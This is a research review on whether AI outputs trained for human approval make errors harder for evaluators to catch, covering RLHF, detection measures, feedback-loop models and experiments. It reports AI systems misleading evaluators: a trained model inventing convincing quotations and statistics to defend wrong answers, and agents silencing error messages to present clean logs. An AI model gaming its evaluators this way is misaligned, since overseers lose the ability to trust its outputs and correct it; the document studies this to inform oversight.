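# Whether AI outputs optimized for approval erode the judgment of the people who evaluate them

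## The proposed feedback loop and how evaluators' errors are measured

Companies that build AI chatbots and assistants train them partly on human approval. Paid raters compare answers, users leave a thumbs-up or a heart, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what people liked. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a wrong answer looks right, it earns approval too, and training can make such answers more common. Some researchers suspect that people who read many answers tuned to please them may get worse at judging those answers, and that because their judgments train the next system, its mistakes may be even harder to notice.

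No study seems to have followed the whole cycle. The evidence covers separate parts of it and comes from different people doing quite different tasks. A fall in evaluators' scores can mean that the AI's errors got subtler, that the evaluators got more lenient, or that they lost ability.

### How approval becomes a training signal

The usual method of training a language model for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses. Raters then compare the model's answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much people would like it. Finally, they train the language model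 to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version.

The reward model normally rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers get equal scores. If 60 percent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer scores about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and the last stage of training pushes the language model towards it. The formula doesn't include ground truth, meaning the correct answer as established independently of the rater's verdict, so correctness affects the scores only as far as raters notice it.

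Developers rely on human ratings because, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) explains, writing down a formula for a good answer is extremely hard, while people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. The same paper cites a review which found that most of the major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement between raters. Agreement would still be a weak check, since raters with the same blind spot agree with each other.

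Users' reactions can be used to train a model, just as raters' choices can. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people leave on its chatbot's messages. Roughly one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that a message would get one, then used its score in training alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28 percent more of them than the baseline. Too much weight on hearts could also produce a model that added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The team proposes using the same score as one of several checks before releasing a new model, so approval can affect which models are released as well as how they are trained. Hearts are probably a poor measure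 of how well users spot errors, though, because they cluster in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

An evaluator is anyone whose verdict developers use to train or select an AI system, whether a paid rater or a user whose reaction the company records. Approval-optimized output comes from a system that developers train or select to win evaluators' approval. Developers usually repeat this process, which makes a feedback loop possible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

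### The four links

The claim that approval-optimized output erodes judgment, and that the erosion feeds back, needs each of these to hold:

1. Selection for approval favours errors that people miss.
2. People who consume the resulting outputs check less, lose skill, or adopt the outputs as their standard of a good answer.
3. Their later verdicts are worse.
4. Those verdicts train the next system.

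Selection alone can lower the share of errors that evaluators catch, even before their judgment changes. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. Half are arithmetic slips, which evaluators catch 90 percent of the time, and half are invented citations, which they catch 30 percent of the time, so they catch 60 percent overall. If training removes every error they caught, five slips and 35 invented citations remain. Evaluators with the same skill would catch only 37.5 percent of the errors in that mix. The system has improved, from 100 errors to 40, but its remaining errors are harder to catch.

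*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues for a feedback loop of this kind. It notes that evaluators can be worn out without developers intending it, as long as work can win approval without being correct and well checked. The loop does not require any intent to deceive, though a system that predicts what its overseer will not inspect, and hides its failures there, would be a further danger.

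The step from reading such outputs to judging badly is less mechanical, and it could involve several different changes in the evaluator. Evaluators may check less because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. That could reverse as soon as something prompts them to look properly. They may also lose skill, which takes practice to restore. If they have absorbed the system's habits as the mark of good work, they may not feel that anything is missing. None of these changes automatically leads to worse verdicts. For example, a programmer who has grown slow at writing code unaided might still spot a bug in someone else's code.

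The last link in the loop requires that worse verdicts change what the reward model learns. The statistical account in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats raters' choices as noisy measurements of a hidden scale of quality. If each rater's judgment varies independently around a stable target, the variation averages out in a large enough dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case where it doesn't average out. If a rater in state $s$ prefers A to B with probability $p_s(A \succ B)$, the reward model learns the average of $p_s$ over the states the raters were in. When most raters have shifted in the same direction, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the shifted average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with strain from distressing annotation work, and they offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data. The algebra is the same whatever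 causes the shift, so it also covers raters whose judgment has changed because of months of fluent AI answers, if such raters exist.

### Catch rate, discrimination and threshold

For example, an evaluator might read 200 answers, 100 wrong and 100 right, and accept or reject each. If she rejects 80 of the wrong ones, her catch rate is 80 percent. The 20 wrong answers she accepts are false approvals, and many papers call their frequency the false positive rate. Suppose she also rejects 10 of the right answers. This last number is necessary because an evaluator who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

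Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, separates two reasons why such numbers change, the evaluator's discrimination and her threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people overseeing AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a detection task. Each answer gives the evaluator some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong answers look worse on average than correct ones, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the groups lie, and the threshold is how wrong an answer must look before she rejects it.

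The standard measure of discrimination is d-prime. With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the share of right answers rejected, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give it as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For this evaluator $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28, so d-prime is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1.

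Suppose a year later she catches only 60 of 100 wrong answers. If she now rejects 3 of 100 right ones, d-prime is 0.25 + 1.88, still about 2.1, so she tells right from wrong about as well as before but has become more lenient. If she still rejects 10 right ones, the same catch rate gives a d-prime of 0.25 + 1.28, about 1.5, so she has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | Catch rate | Right answers rejected | d-prime | Rejection point, in standard deviations above the average right answer | Correct picks when one right and one wrong answer appear side by side |
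|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.28 | 93% |
| Looser threshold | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 1.88 | 93% |
| Poorer discrimination | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.28 | 86% |

A lenient evaluator goes back to catching 80 errors when told to be stricter, but one whose discrimination has fallen can catch 80 again only by rejecting many more right answers. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change of threshold, and this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors' discrimination were declining instead.

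Leniency can even be sensible. If the same evaluator judges 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, she judges 89 percent of them correctly with the original threshold and 93 percent with the looser one, because her most common mistake was rejecting good answers. Her false approvals, however, double from 20 to 40. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking and similarly finds that when the AI is more accurate than the person, readiness to accept its advice improves the result. So a looser threshold after months with a system that is mostly right does not by itself show that judgment has decayed. Whether it does harm depends on the consequences of missing an error.

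It also depends on the kind of verdict that developers collect. Choosing between two answers involves no threshold, since the evaluator only has to say which looks better. On the theory's assumptions, the share of correct choices between a right and a wrong answer is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The last column of the table gives this share. An evaluator who has only become more lenient makes the same pairwise comparisons as before, so the reward model trained on them is no worse. Leniency enters the training data through accept-or-reject verdicts and ratings of single answers, while poorer discrimination degrades both these and pairwise comparisons. An evaluator who has stopped checking may show either change, because someone who looks at less evidence can discriminate less well without having lost any skill.

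Many papers report the threshold as $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, the distance of the rejection point from the midpoint between the two groups. In the example, poorer discrimination moves $c$ from 0.22 to 0.51 even though the evaluator rejects exactly as many right answers as before, because the wrong answers now look more like right ones and this shifts the midpoint. A reader who saw only $c$ would mistake the change for leniency. The sign of $c$ also depends on which response counts as "yes". In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose overseers are themselves language models, a lower $c$ means more rejection. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a lower $c$ means that people needed less evidence to say yes. That study found that AI recommendations loosened people's thresholds with no significant difference in d-prime.

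D-prime is independent of the threshold only if both groups of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Checking this requires graded ratings from evaluators, because accept-or-reject data are not enough. A catch rate of 100 percent makes d-prime infinite, so analysts adjust the counts slightly. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, one evaluator's d-prime has a standard error of about 0.2, so even the fall from 2.1 to 1.5 is near the limit of what chance could produce.

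### Three ways to lack a skill

D-prime depends on both the evaluator and the outputs being evaluated. It can fall because errors have become harder to detect or because the evaluator has become worse at detecting them. Researchers can tell which only by holding either the difficulty of the errors or the evaluator's ability constant.

If the person is the cause, the problem may be one of three that medical writers distinguish: deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) and *AI In Dental Education* define them similarly. Deskilling is the gradual loss of an existing ability through lack of unaided practice. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning a distorted version of an ability from wrong or biased AI output. Among evaluators of code,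 examples might be a veteran who no longer debugs by hand, a graduate who never has, and a reviewer who learned a faulty pattern from the assistant and now marks it as good practice.

A single test without AI may not distinguish the veteran from the graduate. Greengrass predicts that a person who once had the skill will relearn it faster, which is testable but not yet confirmed. He considers seniority an unreliable guide because an experienced doctor facing an unfamiliar kind of case is in a novice's position. An average score could conceal mis-skilling. The reviewer with the faulty pattern may do well on most code but accept nearly every instance of that one mistake and reject correct code that departs from the pattern. A test would have to include the system's characteristic errors to detect this.

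### What a full test would have to measure

To test whether training for approval makes errors harder to see, testers would need a system's answers from before and after that training, a record of which answers are correct, and a panel of evaluators with little exposure to either version. A lower d-prime on the later answers would suggest that the outputs had changed, since the panel was the same. Testers would also have to count the errors, because a system with fewer but subtler errors may still leave its users better off.

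Measuring the effect on evaluators requires keeping the AI outputs fixed. Testers would randomly assign evaluators to work for some weeks with approval-optimized answers, with answers from a comparable system not tuned for approval, or without AI. Before and after this period, all evaluators would judge equivalent mixtures of right and wrong answers unaided. Comparing the AI groups with the group without AI would show how using AI affects judgment, but only comparing the two AI groups would show what optimizing for approval adds. Recording how long evaluators looked at answers and what they checked, and retesting them after an instruction to be careful, would help distinguish inattention from lost skill. Novices would need a comparison group that learned the task without AI, since they have no established skill to lose.

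Then someone would have to train two successor systems that differ only in whose verdicts they learn from, the exposed evaluators' or the comparison group's, and score both against ground truth. A single round could show that the damage carries over to the successors. Whether it grows depends on the loop gain, which is how much further loss of judgment one unit of loss causes in the next round. Estimating the gain takes at least one more round, with evaluators who have worked with the successors.

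Existing preference data are a poor substitute. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, often with a time stamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. They usually omit what the rater had read beforehand and how long the rater had been working, so outsiders cannot check whether a rater's thousandth judgment was worse than the first.

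## Arguments and models of when the loop would grow or stop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the worry that supervising a machine weakens the supervisor. It considered industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic control did the routine work and a human operator stood by in case it failed. Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the controls may perform like the novice. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run plants by hand, were relying on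 skills that their successors would never acquire.

Checking the machine is also difficult. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. He can't retrace its decisions as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. A rater judging a program she could not have written is in much the same position. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her controllers followed fixed rules, however, so an operator who missed a fault did not train the controller to produce faults that were harder to notice.

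Training on human reactions removes that safeguard. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning, which finds by trial and error whatever raises a measured score, will serve easily measured goals much better than other goals. For example, it is easy to measure whether a system persuades someone but hard to measure whether it helps them work out what is true. In his scenario, people cope for a while by noticing when a measure no longer serves its purpose and fixing it. Later the fixes become too complicated for unaided reasoning, and people leave those to trial and error too, guided by another easy measure. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

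In Christiano's account, human reasoning grows weaker only relative to the systems it competes with, so nobody needs to lose any ability. D-prime would fall even for evaluators who had never used AI, because the answers they judge would have changed. The post contains no data and no estimate of how long repairs would keep working, so it is compatible with a long run of successful repairs.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how an overseer's declining skill and the training of AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, could reinforce each other. An alert overseer reads an agent's plan and sometimes withholds approval, but one who is tired or has lost touch with the work approves quickly if the explanation reads well. When developers count those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The overseer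 then has less to examine and gets less practice at examining it, and so approves even more easily the next time. They write that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They call the loop "potential" and support its steps with separate studies, but do not measure the whole loop.

### Whether people will adapt

People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, but Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons why they may not do the same with AI agents. First, a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is already running, which is harder to keep track of. Second, reports of problems are increasing. Developers describe losing focus as they approve an agent's work, and an EEG study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Third, agents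 are changing so fast that people may adapt to one set of failures just as another replaces it. Some improvements in reasoning have made agents more prone to invent tools or misreport what a tool returned.

The first reply works for agents but much less well for chatbots, whose answers a user can evaluate roughly as she would a web page. The second is weak evidence about judgment, since neither boredom nor brain connectivity measures how many errors a person catches. The third is the strongest, because people could be adapting steadily and still fall behind. Bainbridge's point about feedback gives another reason for doubt. Users can learn to distrust autocomplete because they see a wrong word at once in their own sentence, but training for approval favours errors that users don't discover and so can't learn from.

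People who lose skill might still notice and recover. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible way AI can harm a learner's abilities, because assessments that once showed competence now show a decline. It is also in principle the easiest to fix, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. That works where someone runs the assessments, as medical schools do for their trainees, but no one tests the users who rate a chatbot's messages.

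Mitchell and colleagues doubt that approval training will correct itself, even though evaluators can give low ratings to outputs that make checking harder. People often prefer fluent, agreeable, confident answers even when these make them less sceptical, so evaluators may give high ratings to the outputs that should be rated lowest.

### A falling catch rate with no change in the evaluators

The example of arithmetic slips and invented citations covered one round of selection. Over several rounds, the share of wrong answers that evaluators catch keeps falling, then levels off. In an illustrative case, half of a system's wrong answers are obvious, and evaluators catch 80 percent of them. The other half are subtle, and evaluators catch 30 percent. Only approved answers carry over to the next round.

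| | Obvious wrong answers | Subtle wrong answers | Total | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 55% |
| After one round | 10 | 35 | 45 | 41% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 34% |
| After three rounds | 0.4 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 31% |

A falling catch rate therefore does not prove that judgment is declining. These evaluators would still catch 55 percent if they were given the original 100 answers again. The fall also slows, from 14 points to 7 to 3, and the rate cannot drop below 30 percent, the catch rate for subtle errors. A drop below that would need another cause, such as weaker evaluators or a new, even subtler kind of error. Real training, unlike a simple filter, can introduce new kinds of error.

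Judging whether anyone is worse off requires the number of false approvals as well as the percentages. In the table, training removes the rejected errors without replacing them, so false approvals fall from 45 in the first round to about 27 in the second and 18 in the third. If the system still got 100 questions wrong each round and only the mix of errors changed, false approvals would rise from 45 to 59 to 66.

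Some errors escape evaluators because the evidence is out of view. An agent installing software might silence its error messages, leaving a clean log for the evaluator to read. A little algebra shows the direction in which approval pushes a system in such cases. Let $V$ be the average true value of a system's behaviour and $W$ the average value that evaluators put on it from what they can see. Then

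$$W - V = O - U$$

where $O$ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the behaviour and $U$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Compare the system with the highest possible $V$ to the system with the highest possible $W$. The second has at least as high a $W$ and at most as high a $V$, so unless the two tie on both counts, $W - V$ is larger for the second. Its evaluators must overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

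Less underestimation is harmless in itself, though an agent might waste effort displaying good work when it could be doing more of it. More overestimation means that evaluators are wrong about more of what they approve. If every answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator is sure of her verdict, $O$ is the share of all answers that she wrongly approves. The argument assumes that the evaluator is competent, that her preferences are fixed, and that training reaches the best possible score. Trying harder would not help her much, because she cannot see the missing evidence. The argument supports the first link of the loop but does not address whether evaluators' judgment declines.

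### How a decline would compound

Suppose that judgment does decline. Testers measure it on a fixed set of answers and find that the first round of exposure has cost evaluators $x$ points of their catch rate. Their weaker verdicts shape the next system, which costs them a further $gx$ points, where $g$ is the loop gain. The round after that costs $g^2x$, and so on. If $g$ is below 1, the losses add up to

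$$x + gx + g^2x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-g}$$

An initial loss of 10 points grows to a total of 20 at $g = 0.5$ and 50 at $g = 0.8$. At $g = 1$, another 10 points are lost every round, and above 1 the loss grows each round. The decline then stops only if there is a floor, such as a set of errors so obvious that anyone would catch them.

A loop that levels off looks much like a runaway one at first. After two rounds, the total loss is 18 points at $g = 0.8$ and 20 points at $g = 1$. A catch rate near 50 percent, measured on 100 wrong answers, has a standard error of about 5 points, so a study of that size could not distinguish these losses. After five rounds, the losses are 34 and 50 points. The formula assumes a constant gain and permanent losses. Evaluators who recovered some skill between rounds would lose less.

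The gain $g$ is the product of the strengths of four steps: how far a loss of judgment shifts the verdicts, how far the verdicts shift the reward model, how far the reward model shifts the outputs, and how far the new outputs erode the evaluators' judgment. If each step passes on 80 percent of the change it receives, $g$ is 0.41 and the initial 10 points grow to 17. The loop can run away only if at least one step amplifies the change it receives.

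The final stage of RLHF can amplify. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20 percent of labels come from raters in an altered state, who are 15 points likelier than usual to prefer a certain style of answer. The overall preference for that style moves from 50 to 53 percent, which widens the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.12. At the theoretical end point of training, the odds of the favoured answer against the other rise by a factor of

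$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With $\lambda$ at 1, the odds rise by 13 percent. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 they more than triple, and two answers that had been equally likely would appear in a ratio of about 77 to 23. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and real training need not reach the theoretical end point. The example still shows that a gain above 1 is possible in principle, even if most raters are unaffected.

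The gain should be highest when the people who use the outputs all day also supply the ratings, since any loss of skill then directly makes the labels worse. It also rises when the reward includes no outside check, such as a test suite or a measured outcome, and when the drift penalty is weak.

Fresh raters lower the loop's gain. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's arithmetic, the shift in the labels is proportional to the share that affected raters supply. If unexposed people supplied half of the labels and the other steps stayed the same, a gain of 0.8 would drop to 0.4, and the total loss would drop from 50 points to 17. But the new raters must have sound judgment. The later operators in Bainbridge's plants would have been new to the job but would have lacked the skills of those who once ran the plants by hand. Ground truth also lowers the gain, because it supplies a part of the reward that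 evaluators' judgment can't affect. Visible failures help too, because a crash can both correct a program's label and give the person who approved the program a reason to look harder next time.

No estimate of $g$ for a real system seems to exist.

### A formal threshold for shared beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how beliefs spread that contains something close to the loop gain. In the model, one AI advises $N-1$ users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new, noisy measurement. The AI pools the users' beliefs, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and reports the result. Each user then gives this result a weight $\lambda_2$ when combining it with her own measurements. Users treat the AI as an independent source, but its report partly reflects their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence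 twice. The AI then learns from these double-counted beliefs.

One trip around this loop multiplies existing confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. When that product is 1 or less, the users' estimates converge on the truth. When it exceeds 1, the group becomes certain of a false value, because new measurements add only a constant amount of information per round while the loop multiplies existing confidence. The errors in the first few measurements become fixed before later evidence can outweigh them. In simulations, the group found the right answer when the product was 0.9, and all 15 runs ended on a wrong one when it was 1.1. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

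People in this model measure as well as before, but the whole population ends up wrong because it misunderstands where the AI's opinion comes from. Users who knew how much of the AI's answer echoed their own opinions could discount that part, so the remedy would also differ from one for declining measurement skill. Developers make a similar mistake if they treat ratings as independent of the system they are training. Qiu and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who observe that current alignment methods treat human feedback as an oracle that the AI cannot influence. If the AI can influence feedback, it may win approval either by satisfying people's preferences or by changing them.

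Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language, in which 100 agents consulted an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the agents converged on an extreme view. The researchers used the same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, for both the agents and the authority, and specified in its instructions how much the agents should trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about people.

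Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. Their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, turned downward when each of three new model versions arrived. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They acknowledge that something else might have changed on the same dates. Variety of ideas also differs from skill at finding errors, and people can agree more because they have all become better informed.

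### Models in which skill decays

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a loss of ability directly. A person has a skill level $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and hands a share $p$ of her tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$. Both quantities change over time:

$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\theta\right]$$

$$\dot p = \kappa p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

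In the first equation, tasks she does herself raise her skill, and tasks she delegates let it decay at a rate set by $\Delta$. In the second, she delegates more, at a speed set by $\kappa$, whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than her own. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

If she always delegates the same share of tasks, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With $\Delta = 2$, that level is 0.67 if she delegates a fifth of her tasks and 0.33 if she delegates half. If her reliance instead responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and her starting point determines which one she reaches. For example, if she and the AI both have skill 0.5 and $\Delta$ is still 2, she moves towards full delegation if she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks,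 and towards none if she starts with less. Novices are in more danger because the less skill a person has, the smaller the initial share of delegated tasks that leads to full dependence.

Better AI makes the slide more likely. If the AI and the person both have a skill of 0.8, the slide starts at a ninth of her tasks. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts below the AI's level may do better with its help at first but eventually does worse than she would have without it. In their simulations, this reversal can come much later when the AI is more capable.

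In one variant of the model, Huang and Vishnoi let the person misjudge the AI's skill, and find that overestimating it enlarges the range of starting points that lead to dependence. Suppose the AI's real skill in the example is 0.5 but it looks like 0.8. The person's reliance and skill then follow the same path as if it really were 0.8. If her own skill is 0.5, she tips into dependence once she relies on the AI for a ninth of her tasks or less, compared with a third if she saw the AI accurately. Her work also gets worse, because the AI's real skill is still 0.5. This bears on approval-optimized output because an assistant tuned to seem more competent than it is could cause loss of skill in this way without any retraining.

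The equations cover only part of the loop. In them, an external evaluator, such as a teacher, grades the work by a fixed standard throughout, and the AI doesn't learn from anyone's verdicts. The skill they model is skill at doing the task, not at judging it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) connects the two skills in words, warning about people who can delegate "but not accurately judge the outcome". Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data, but they explain that someone could do so by recording which tasks people delegate and occasionally testing those people without AI.

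Skill falls to zero in the model partly because of simplifying assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi assume that unused skill decays to zero and, in the main version, that people learn nothing from the AI's work. When they allow some learning from it, the model still has two outcomes, but people who become dependent on the AI end up with skill between zero and the AI's own level.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is more pessimistic about recovery. Its equation for human capability $H$, when people delegate a share $D$ of their tasks, is

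$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

Learning depends on the skill a person already has, so it nearly stops as $H$ approaches zero. The paper concludes that even taking the AI away would not restore what people had lost. If the constant $\varepsilon$ is above zero, however, a little learning continues even at zero skill, so recovery is slow but possible. In both this equation and Huang and Vishnoi's, a lapsed expert is also identical to a beginner with the same current skill. If people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, as Greengrass predicts, the equations exaggerate how permanent the damage would be.

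*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a similar cycle in words. As AI improves, people delegate simpler tasks, lose skill through lack of practice, and then find still more tasks worth delegating. The paper acknowledges that no long-term study has tested the complete loop. None of these skill models includes an AI that trains on the weakened person's approval, while the belief model includes training on approval but no loss of skill.

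### Why raters from the same pool cannot reveal a shared decline

Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts preference labels held out from its training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can miss a change in raters' judgment if the test labels come from the same affected raters, because the change shifts the training data and the test labels in the same direction.

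Suppose raters compare many pairs consisting of a correct answer and a fluent wrong one, and at first 65 percent of their choices favour the correct answer. A reward model that learns the majority preference picks the correct answer in every pair, so it agrees with 65 percent of the test labels. A few years later, the raters have all declined in the same way, and only 35 percent of their choices favour the correct answer. A new reward model learns the new majority preference and picks the wrong answer every time. It also agrees with 65 percent of the new test labels, so the test score is unchanged even though accuracy on these pairs has fallen from 100 percent to zero.

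Agreement between raters, a weak check at best, would not change either. Two raters judging the same pair independently would make the same choice 54.5 percent of the time in both periods, because a 65–35 split produces the same agreement whichever answer the majority prefers.

More labels from the same pool of raters may also create false confidence. Raters who share an employer and a schedule and read similar AI answers are likely to make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. An auditor who treated them as 1,000 independent raters would think the estimate was between four and five times as precise as it was, although the correlation does not itself cause the shift in the average.

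A change in raters' labels over time would be ambiguous, because the answers they rate change too. To detect a decline in judgment, an auditor needs a reference that the decline hasn't affected. The auditor could have current raters judge old answers again and compare the new verdicts with the originals, compare current raters with people who have had little exposure to AI, or test raters on questions with established correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system, such as whether they catch planted errors. An AI judge trained on the same raters' choices would not be independent, because it could learn the same shift in judgment. Ground truth is the most dependable reference, but it is often missing for the tasks where developers rely on human approval.

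## Experiments on whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the loop's first link, that selection for approval favours errors people miss. The researchers trained language models on each of two tasks with established correct answers, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training.

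One task tested reading comprehension with questions from QuALITY, a public dataset, about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 34 on average.

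For the reading task, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues had recruited more people but dropped those who were careless in a practice phase or agreed blindly with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they never saw the same question twice.

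The training used three rewards. Two were reward models for reading, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They based this rule on a pilot in which evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between evaluators' verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

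| Task and reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after | All verdicts wrong before | All verdicts wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract says false approvals rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60 percent on both tasks. Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

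Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and found that the wrong answers became more convincing after training. Using the same questions rules out the simplest selection effect, in which training removes the easy questions from the pool of errors and leaves the hard ones.

Greater leniency can't explain the whole result either. In the reading task, about half the model's answers were right, so an evaluator who approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time. They must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and since the same people judged both versions of the model without knowing which was which, the cause lay in the answers. The experiment did not test whether anyone lost an ability,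 although one of the paper's headings reads "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate".

Most evaluators showed the effect. Error rates rose for 71 and 76 percent of them in the two reading comparisons and for nine of the ten programmers, though with so few programmers that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Evaluators put at least as much effort into the later outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

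Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. False approvals rose much less than they did with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than further training alone, caused most of the increase.

### What the misleading answers looked like

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing, while the earlier model's were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Some arguments used real fragments of the passage selectively, so looking them up didn't expose the error. The earlier model also tended to contradict itself by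 arguing for one option and then the other, while the trained model more often stuck to its wrong answer and made subtler errors in reasoning about causes.

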